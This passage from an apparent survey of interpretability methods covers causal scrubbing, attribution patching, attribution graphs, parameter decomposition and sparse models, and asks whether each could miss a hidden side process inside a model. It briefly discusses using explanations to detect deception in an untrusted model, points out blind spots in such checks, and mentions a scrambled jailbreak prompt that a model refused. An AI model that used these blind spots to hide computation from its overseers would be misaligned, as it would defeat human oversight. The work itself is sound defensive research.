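The side process could also share a component with the task. If A records whether the first number is odd as well as whether it is above 3, scrubbing scrambles the extra information whenever it swaps A's activation. The loss stays the same as long as the answer doesn't depend on that information. A hypothesis that includes A can therefore get a perfect score even if A also does something else.

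A hypothesis can recover all of the loss even if it leaves out a side process that changes the output. Suppose C reverses the network's answer whenever the third number is 7. With random digits, the intact network is wrong 10 percent of the time. In a scrubbed run, C gets its digit from an unrelated input, so it reverses answers just as often, but on different inputs. The error rate is still 10 percent, so a hypothesis without C recovers all of the loss. Comparing the intact and scrubbed networks' answers on each input would reveal the problem, because 18 percent of them differ.

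Readers of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposed this comparison of individual answers. Redwood's side replied that it would penalise a hypothesis for failing to explain random noise. A rule inside the model that is active on some inputs without changing average performance would usually count as noise too. One reader objected that such a rule might be crucial on other inputs, so leaving it out could lead to wrong predictions of the model's behaviour there. The reply makes sense if the goal is to explain average performance, but the objection is stronger if the goal is to find a side process, since that process may be dismissed as noise. Comparing individual answers would still miss C if the dataset contained no 7s, because causal scrubbing can only build its tests from inputs in the dataset.

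The share of loss that a hypothesis fails to recover puts no upper bound on the computation a side process could use, because a process that never affects the loss would add nothing to that share. In the parentheses network, the missing 28 percent came from features that the hypothesis got slightly wrong and pathways it left out.

Redwood Research suggested using such explanations to detect deception. A researcher would search for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions, then look for signs of deception in their structure. Because the explanations would be of the models' actions, the approach could detect only processes that influence those actions.

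## Attribution scores and the unexplained part of attribution graphs

Ablation and causal scrubbing need at least one extra run of the model for every change they test, which becomes impractical when the components are small. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so replacing them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution methods estimate all these effects together, and one family also records how much of the influence on an answer it can't trace.

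### Estimating many ablations from one gradient

Attribution patching starts with a run on a normal prompt $x$ and another on an altered prompt $x'$, such as the same sentence with different names. A backward pass through the first run gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss $L$ would change with each number inside the network. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts gives an estimate of what swapping the outputs would do:

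$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

Here $n(x)$ is the output of component $n$ on prompt $x$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimate for every component in the network. The estimate is exact if the loss changes linearly as the output moves from $n(x)$ to $n(x')$, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

Attention is a common source of errors in gradient-based estimates. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and scores the first 8 higher than the second. Softmax then puts 99.97 percent of the attention on the first token. On the altered prompt the difference is −2, which would reduce the first token's share to 12 percent, a drop of 88 percentage points. But the softmax curve is almost flat at 8, so the gradient there predicts a drop of only 0.3 points. Kramár's group fixes this by recomputing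 the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

Estimates can also go wrong when a component has opposing effects. If a neuron raises the loss by 1.00 through one route and lowers it by 0.95 through another, its true effect is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second route by 5 percent, the estimate shrinks to 0.0025 and the neuron looks irrelevant. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time so that the two routes no longer cancel, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Neither helps with the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues described, because both still work from the intact model.

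Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with flat regions by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), is the one Li and Subramani used to compare circuits across tasks. It scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$\big(z'_u - z_u\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

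where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and altered prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $e$ and $e'$ are the vectors that the model looks up for the two prompts' tokens. Five steps ($m = 5$) are enough in practice. In the attention example, the gradients at score differences of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 give an estimated drop of 75 points, much closer to the true 88. The real method blends the token vectors, so scores inside the network needn't move in equal steps like these.

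On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG were at least as faithful as circuits found with a single gradient, and sometimes far more so. On subject-verb agreement, the single-gradient circuit was completely unfaithful until it included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. But on IOI, the standard test of choosing the right name, both kinds of circuit levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits found by actually replacing activations quickly passed 0.8.

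The individual scores are less reliable than the circuits. EAP-IG's total error in estimating real effects was not consistently lower than the single-gradient method's, and both errors were large compared with the difference between them. EAP-IG did better mainly because it ranked the few most important connections more accurately. Kramár and colleagues also tested only rankings, since they expect users to measure the top components properly afterwards. So there is little basis for treating a sum of attribution scores as a share of the computation.

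### A bound on missed effects

A wrongly high score does little harm, because researchers will find the mistake when they actually replace the component. A wrongly low score is a bigger problem, because nobody will check that component. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a statistical check on all the components outside the highest-scoring group, for example those outside the top 1,024.

The check replaces a random subset of components with their values from the altered prompt, records how much the loss changes, and repeats this many times. The average change when a component is in the subset, minus the average change when it isn't, estimates the component's own effect. Suppose the loss rises by 0.030 on average when a certain neuron is in the subset and by 0.028 when it isn't, and the difference of 0.002 has a standard error of 0.001. Then the neuron's effect is below about 0.0043 with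 99 percent confidence.

For the remaining components, the researchers look for the smallest threshold $\theta$ at which they can reject, for every component, the hypothesis that its effect is $\theta$ or more. This reverses the usual statistical test by assuming a large effect unless the data rule it out, so the bound stays loose without enough rounds.

The bound limits the average effect of any single low-scoring component, as measured by one score over a given set of prompt pairs. It barely constrains the combined effect of many such components. If a million neurons each have an effect below 0.0043, their total effect is only guaranteed to be below 4,300, far larger than any realistic loss. Two components that back each other up can both satisfy the bound. A component that matters on only one prompt, or that helps on some prompts and hurts on others, can also have a small average effect.

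The calculation also assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together, but backups violate this assumption. A second assumption is that the measurements are close to normally distributed. The researchers found this mostly reasonable on inspection, but suggest resampling the data as a more reliable alternative, though it takes more computation.

Even a perfect version of this test would miss a side process that doesn't affect the score. It would also miss one that affects the output but has the same activations on both prompts, since replacing those activations changes nothing.

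### From components to attribution graphs

Attribution patching scores the network's existing components, which often mix unrelated features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a separate set of features, called a dictionary, to do the work of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the reconstructed output of the MLP block at layer $l$ is

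$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}\, a^{k},$$

where the matrices $W^{k \to l}$ hold what each feature writes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. This arrangement is called a cross-layer transcoder. The older version, a per-layer transcoder, trains a separate dictionary for each block.

Replacing the MLP blocks with these reconstructions gives a model built from features that people can often interpret. But small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and the errors compound. With the largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model matched the original's top prediction on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

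To study one prompt closely, they compute the error $y^{l} - \hat{y}^{\,l}$ at every token and layer, which is the difference between the MLP block's actual output and the features' reconstruction of it, and add it back as a fixed vector. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Since the correction guarantees this, the match is not evidence that the features work the way the original model does.

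An attribution graph maps influence in this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error vectors and the possible output tokens. An edge from one feature to another has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly the second responds to what the first writes. Because everything between features is frozen or linear, the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches an error node.

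### Deriving the two scores

To measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, the researchers first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total for the receiving node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. $A$ holds the influence of single steps, $A^2$ that of paths with two steps, and so on. The total influence over all paths is

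$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The sum ends, because edges only run forward through the network. Multiplying $I + B$ by $I - A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, cancels every term except $I$, which gives

$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Now take a made-up graph with three nodes (an input token, an error node and a feature) and one output. The feature's input is +6 from the token and −4 from the error node, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The output gets +9 from the feature and +1 from the error node, or 0.9 and 0.1. With rows and columns in the order token, error, feature, output,

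$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom row of $B$ is (0.54, 0.46, 0.9, 0). The token's influence on the output is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The error node's is 0.1 directly and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 through the feature.

The replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens on the output, which is 0.54 here. The other 0.46 of the influence comes from the error node. The two must sum to 1 because every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node.

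The completeness score looks at single steps instead of whole paths. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.) For each feature and output $n$, let $\varepsilon_n$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, and let $w_n$ be its influence on the output, with a weight of 1 for the output itself. Then

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{\sum_n w_n (1 - \varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n w_n} = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.76.$$

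This is higher than the replacement score because a path that starts at an error node still gets credit for its later steps between features.

Both scores depend on how the calculation treats negative weights. When weights are replaced by their absolute values, the error node's −4 accounts for 40 percent of the feature's input, although in the actual sum it partly cancels the token's +6. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In the example, that would raise the replacement score from 0.54 to 0.90 and the completeness score from 0.76 to 0.95, with no change to the network or its features.

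### What the scores say about real models

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both dictionaries in the table have 10 million features.

| | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

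The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer features and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If about 80 percent of the input at each step comes from nodes other than error nodes, the chance of avoiding error nodes for 2.3 steps is $0.8^{2.3}$, or 60 percent. For the per-layer features, using 78 percent and 3.7 steps, the chance is $0.78^{3.7}$, or 40 percent. These rough estimates are close to the actual replacement scores.

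Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original computation. On an analogy about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer dictionary reduced to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the Copenhagen and Denmark features do reinforce each other through the layers, the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Its replacement score would then be higher partly because it describes a different mechanism.

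When an attribution graph has a replacement score of 0.61, the other 39 percent is computation that the features failed to capture. This computation affected the answer, because the graph includes only the error nodes' influence on the answer. Most of it could be ordinary work on the task, so the score doesn't mean that 39 percent of the model's computation is off-task.

People can't read whole graphs, which may have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the graph had a completeness score of 0.87 when cut to 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams that the researchers discuss also leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as ones indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. The researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

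Tests in the original model partly support the graphs. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the first was ablated. When the researchers slightly changed activations in both the original model and the local replacement model, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences compounded in later layers, where the direction of the response gradually drifted and its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A graph may therefore be roughly right about individual steps, but a path of many steps is much less certain. Other researchers decompose the model's own weights instead of training a separate imitation.

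### What is in the reconstruction error

The size of the error vectors is a separate measure from their influence on the answer. In the 18-layer model, the largest dictionary left an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features left an error of 21.7 percent, with 235 features active per token.

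A dictionary can have a larger reconstruction error and still get higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training such dictionaries, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are higher than the 18-layer model's scores, even though the features explain less of the variance in the MLP outputs, only 70 to 80 percent. One of its examples is the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which is probably easier than the prompts Ameisen and colleagues used. Scores from different models and prompts are therefore hard to compare.

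An average can also hide large differences between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer dictionaries on Qwen3-8B-Base. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share of the variance was 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers but over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. When the dictionaries instead learned how to distribute 360 active features per token across the 36 layers, features shifted from the last layers to the middle ones and both graph scores rose, but the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. Overall, 27 percent of the variance remained unexplained. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, where attention sinks tend to form.

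The error is partly systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a related kind of dictionary, which reconstructs a model's activations from the activations themselves. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. The part of the error that the function couldn't predict may be different in kind, and a better way of choosing active features at run time barely reduced it.

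These results make it less likely that bigger dictionaries alone will eliminate the error. They don't show that the error contains a side process, since ordinary computation that doesn't fit the dictionary's format well would also leave structured errors.

The error can also be concentrated in the prompts where an explanation matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the words scrambled to get past its safety training, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. The dictionary was presumably trained on little text like this, and a good average score on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a good score on such prompts.

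### Attention and inactive features

Error nodes represent only what the features miss in the MLP blocks. Because the graph freezes attention patterns, it records what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but not how the model found the earlier token, which is the interesting part of the task. This edge still raises both scores because it involves no error node.

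Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention in terms of pairs of features. Before softmax, a head's score for attending from one token to another is a product of the two tokens' residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$q^{\top} W_{QK}\, k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with errors and constants}$$

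Here $q$ and $k$ are the streams at the attending and attended tokens, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only in the input that 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads used to decide where to attend. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

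This method breaks down attention scores before softmax, so it doesn't automatically show which competing tokens kept a head from attending elsewhere. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it identified "correct answer" features that direct attention to the right option, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features. The researchers also tried replacing the attention layers with learned features, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They switched to features of the residual stream at each layer, which made the steps through MLP blocks nonlinear again.

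*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also replaces each layer's ordinary attention heads with thousands of simple ones, few of them active at a time. In 2026, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* made attribution graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B, with learned features for both attention and MLP blocks and a list of the feature pairs behind each attention link. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model to have sparse attention. The retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90 percent of the attribution between features, and 3.4 times fewer heads. These figures describe the retrained network, so we can't tell from them what the rest of the attention in the original GPT-2 was doing.

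Inactive features can also matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active until features for a familiar name suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan includes only active features by default, so it leaves out this suppression, even though the model might have declined to answer without the suppression. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, for instance after comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, but the dictionary contains tens of millions of candidates.

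### Activity with no path to the output

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to "green" and are active when a model has to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature seems to be about numerical colour codes. When the model has to give the code for green, suppressing this feature changes the answer to the code for blue. Its activity on the grass question is an example of computation that is useful on other inputs.

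The graph scores give little or no weight to such activity. Suppose the three-node example also had a hundred strongly active features that got all their input from the error node and passed nothing to the output. They would not influence the output, so the replacement score would still be 0.54 and the completeness score 0.76. Off-task content in the error vector would not change the scores either, unless something on a path to the output responded to it.

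In practice, such features may never appear in the graph. Pruning removes the least influential nodes first, and to save memory, Hanna and Ameisen calculated incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. A graph also explains the output at a single position, so computation that prepares a later word may have no path to the current one, though it can appear in the graph for that later word. A side process that never affects any output would not count towards any graph's scores.

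Reconstruction error measures how well the features reproduce everything the MLP blocks write, whether or not the output depends on it. A low error would not rule out a side process, because the dictionary could contain accurate features for that process too. To detect one, someone would have to examine the active features that don't influence the answer and work out what they represent.

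## Counting the weights a network uses on one input

Attribution graphs describe a model through features that researchers train separately, so whatever the features miss ends up in error nodes. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and estimates which parts each input needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) applied this method to a language model with 67 million weights. On average, the model used 205 of its 9,972 live parts per token, or 2.1 percent.

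### Splitting a matrix and scoring the parts

Most of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. The simplest kind of matrix, a rank-one matrix, reads its input along one direction $v$ and writes along one direction $u$. It takes the dot product of $v$ with the input and multiplies $u$ by the result. The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of such matrices:

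$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a parameter subcomponent. The last term, $\Delta$, is the part of the matrix not captured by the subcomponents, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent mechanisms in superposition.

A subcomponent usually contributes a little to every entry of its matrix. One of the model's MLP matrices has about 2.4 million weights (768 × 3,072), and a subcomponent specified by only 3,840 numbers can contribute to all of them. The 2.1 percent is a share of subcomponents, so it doesn't mean that 97.9 percent of the weights could be zero.

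A second network, the causal importance function, gives each subcomponent a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The score limits how far anyone may turn that subcomponent down. Its strength, or mask, is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The model's output should stay about the same for every possible choice of the $r_c$. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the scores together, penalising high scores so that as few subcomponents as possible count as used.

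The importance function is itself an eight-layer transformer. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times the 28 million it helps decompose. The target network's other 39 million weights are in the embedding and unembedding, which the researchers did not decompose. The importance function reads the whole text, including later tokens, and the target network's output has to be preserved at every position. A subcomponent therefore counts as used even if it only helps with a later prediction.

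### Removing parts in any combination

Most circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose that subcomponent A adds 4 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 4:

| Change | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| Remove both | 0 |
| Remove only A | −4 |
| Remove only B | +4 |
| Halve A and keep B | −2 |

A and B look unused if the only test is to remove both, but both count as used if removing any combination of the parts marked unused has to leave the output unchanged. Marking only A as used wouldn't be enough, because removing B would still change the logit. In the made-up ten-unit network, the stricter rule would count the cancelling pair and the two task units as used, but not the three side units.

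The stricter rule also excludes decompositions unrelated to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text when all other parts are off. Removing all the unused parts at once would leave the output unchanged, and the count would be one part per input. But the parts would amount to a lookup table, and turning on a few that belong to other texts would ruin the output. A decomposition that still works when any combination of unused parts is removed lets researchers merge explanations. If one text needs the set of parts $S_1$ and another needs $S_2$, a network with both sets switched on should handle both texts.

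Nobody can test every combination, so researchers have to sample. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, chose the strengths at random and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In language models, random sampling missed the worst cases, and a deliberate search could find permitted combinations that made the output worse than random guessing. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the $r_c$ to do the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

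The choice of rule can greatly change the count. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the subcomponents behind this prediction found six that were enough when all the others were removed at once. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. With only these six left on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and the same six also worked for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on as well, the probability fell below 0.0005.

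Repeating the search with an adversary gave 150 subcomponents instead of six. This set still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The researchers think all 150 probably play some role, because the six promote "her" without suppressing the pathways that lead to other words. The set of six outperforms the full model for much the same reason that some circuits score above 100 percent. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced this work on LessWrong, says the result casts doubt on most methods for finding subnetworks, since they use no adversary.

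### The 2.1 percent and its cost

The researchers started with 38,912 subcomponents for the four-layer model. By the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token. The share of live subcomponents above zero rose from 1.2 percent in the first layer to 2.6 percent in the last.

The percentage depends on what counts as live. The 205 are 0.5 percent of the original 38,912. In another test, the researchers counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, which left between 6,500 and 7,000. The 205 would be about 3 percent of that total. The total hardly changed when the researchers allowed anywhere from half to four times as many subcomponents, so it probably reflects something about the network. In the same test, transcoders, the feature dictionaries behind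 attribution graphs, used nearly all the features available to them.

Keeping only the used subcomponents makes the model noticeably worse:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Used ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
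| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents correspond to the loss of 2.94. At that loss, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach each loss, which for 2.94 was about 12 percent.

The table also shows that the supposedly unused subcomponents contribute something together, since leaving them on at random strengths gives a lower loss than removing them. The researchers deliberately didn't train the decomposition to do well with only the used subcomponents on. They say it could easily have reached almost perfect scores that way without capturing any more of the model's computation.

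### How much robustness is enough

Random removals do much less damage than the worst ones. The researchers searched for the worst by running the adversary for different numbers of steps, letting it remove only what the method had scored as less than fully important. They measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches found removals that made the output far worse than assigning equal probabilities.

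Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable in a network with superposition. Suppose that 10,000 unused parts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves about 5,000 positive contributions, which add up to 50. Complete robustness would require counting all 10,000 parts as used, even though they contribute only noise.

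To keep the adversary from exploiting noise like this, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same choices for every text in a batch. Noise differs from text to text, so a choice that does damage across many texts is more likely to reveal a real flaw in the decomposition. The divergence of 40.2 came from a test with this restriction on a batch of 128 texts, so it is hard to attribute to noise alone, although the adversary had tens of thousands of strengths to tune.

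The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting from the removals someone would realistically want to make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. This choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, so weakness to finely tuned removals might never cause a problem. They still think their decomposition should be more robust, and suspect that much higher robustness is possible.

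This standard is sensible for editing a model, but less so for measuring how much of a network an output depends on, because some combinations of the parts outside the 2.1 percent can still change the output completely. The largest model decomposed in this work is tiny by current standards, although the announcement describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

### Why most unused parts are there for other inputs

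If an average token uses 2.1 percent of the live subcomponents, then an average live subcomponent is used at 2.1 percent of tokens, or about one in 49, because both figures count the same pairs of tokens and subcomponents. Live subcomponents that are unused at one token therefore matter at others, almost by definition.

A subcomponent can go unused because the input has nothing in the direction that $v$ reads, so the dot product is zero and the subcomponent writes nothing. It can also go unused because it feeds a neuron that stays off on that input. For example, several subcomponents in the model's third layer matter mainly at the first character of an emoticon. Editing one of them made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

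Some subcomponents are used far more often than others. Two that direct attention to recent tokens are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Similar prompts also share many subcomponents. For "The prince lost his crown", the search with an adversary found 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared at the same positions in the graph for the similar prompt about a princess.

A subcomponent with low importance can still be active. It might respond strongly to an input and write a large vector whose effect later parts of the network suppress. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore record the strength of each response separately, and they expect superposition to cause more subcomponents to respond than are important. The 2.1 percent includes only the subcomponents needed to produce the output, and the share doing some computation at that token is probably larger.

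The method also relies on different mechanisms being in use at different times. One of the researchers said in a comment under the announcement that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every token. It could then count a subcomponent as used without showing that the subcomponent combined two unrelated jobs. Some subcomponents already seem to combine unrelated jobs, such as one of those that respond to female names, which is also active in scientific text.

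### Connections that help on no input

Some connections in a network may not be useful on any input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They trained a transcoder for the MLP block, then calculated a virtual weight for each pair of connected units, such as a token and a feature or a feature and an output logit. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream, and it depends on how strongly the second unit reads the direction the first writes.

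This model's stream has only 256 dimensions but connects thousands of units, so their directions overlap. Many pairs of units have sizeable virtual weights that aren't needed for either unit's function. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token of the prompt is "IN", and its largest direct virtual weight favours the output "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other pathways usually outweigh it, so it has little effect on the final probabilities.

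Turner and colleagues measure this effect with a score they call effectiveness:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit on input $x$, and the variance is taken under the output probabilities $p$. The result estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. It is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the output unchanged. A separate score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

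They then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing the first 45 percent raised the loss by 0.00015 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). Removing 70 percent raised it by 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The intact model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly, so the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights account for about 0.2 percent of the model's improvement over guessing.

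Writing out every virtual weight turns 2.9 million weights into 331 million, because each pair of units gets its own number. Removing 70 percent of the virtual weights therefore doesn't show that 70 percent of the network is unnecessary, since the 30 percent that remain still outnumber the original weights by about 34 to 1. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly as many numbers as in the original model, hurt performance badly. Virtual weights are also products of several real matrices, so nobody can delete one by editing a real weight.

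Two other features of the design could make pruning look less harmful than it is. First, as in attribution graphs, the researchers add the transcoder's error back without scoring or pruning it, so pruning never removes any useful computation in the error. Second, they average effectiveness over about 537 million tokens, so a weight that matters a great deal on a very rare kind of text could have a low average and be among the first pruned, with little effect on the average loss.

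Judging by the helpfulness scores, much of what remains seems useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent had no effect. The others were harmful on average, although many scores were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects totaled about 13 times the harmful ones. The most helpful 2.4 percent of the weights provided 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99 percent took 13.6 percent of them. The researchers conclude that better pruning scores are unlikely to make this description of the model much sparser. They think that would require a different choice of units.

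### Training a model with few weights

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues made the network itself sparse. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a string. For each task, they used mean ablation to search for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, meaning it typically gave the right answer a probability of 86 percent. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on general text. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance.

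Understanding a circuit also led to a correct prediction about the whole model. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average and cause errors, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed this way.

The researchers estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also made it worse at predicting general text. The researchers have struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. As a possible workaround, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with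 learned maps between their activations. Changing a feature in the sparse model could then change the dense model's output in the expected direction, but they describe these results as preliminary.

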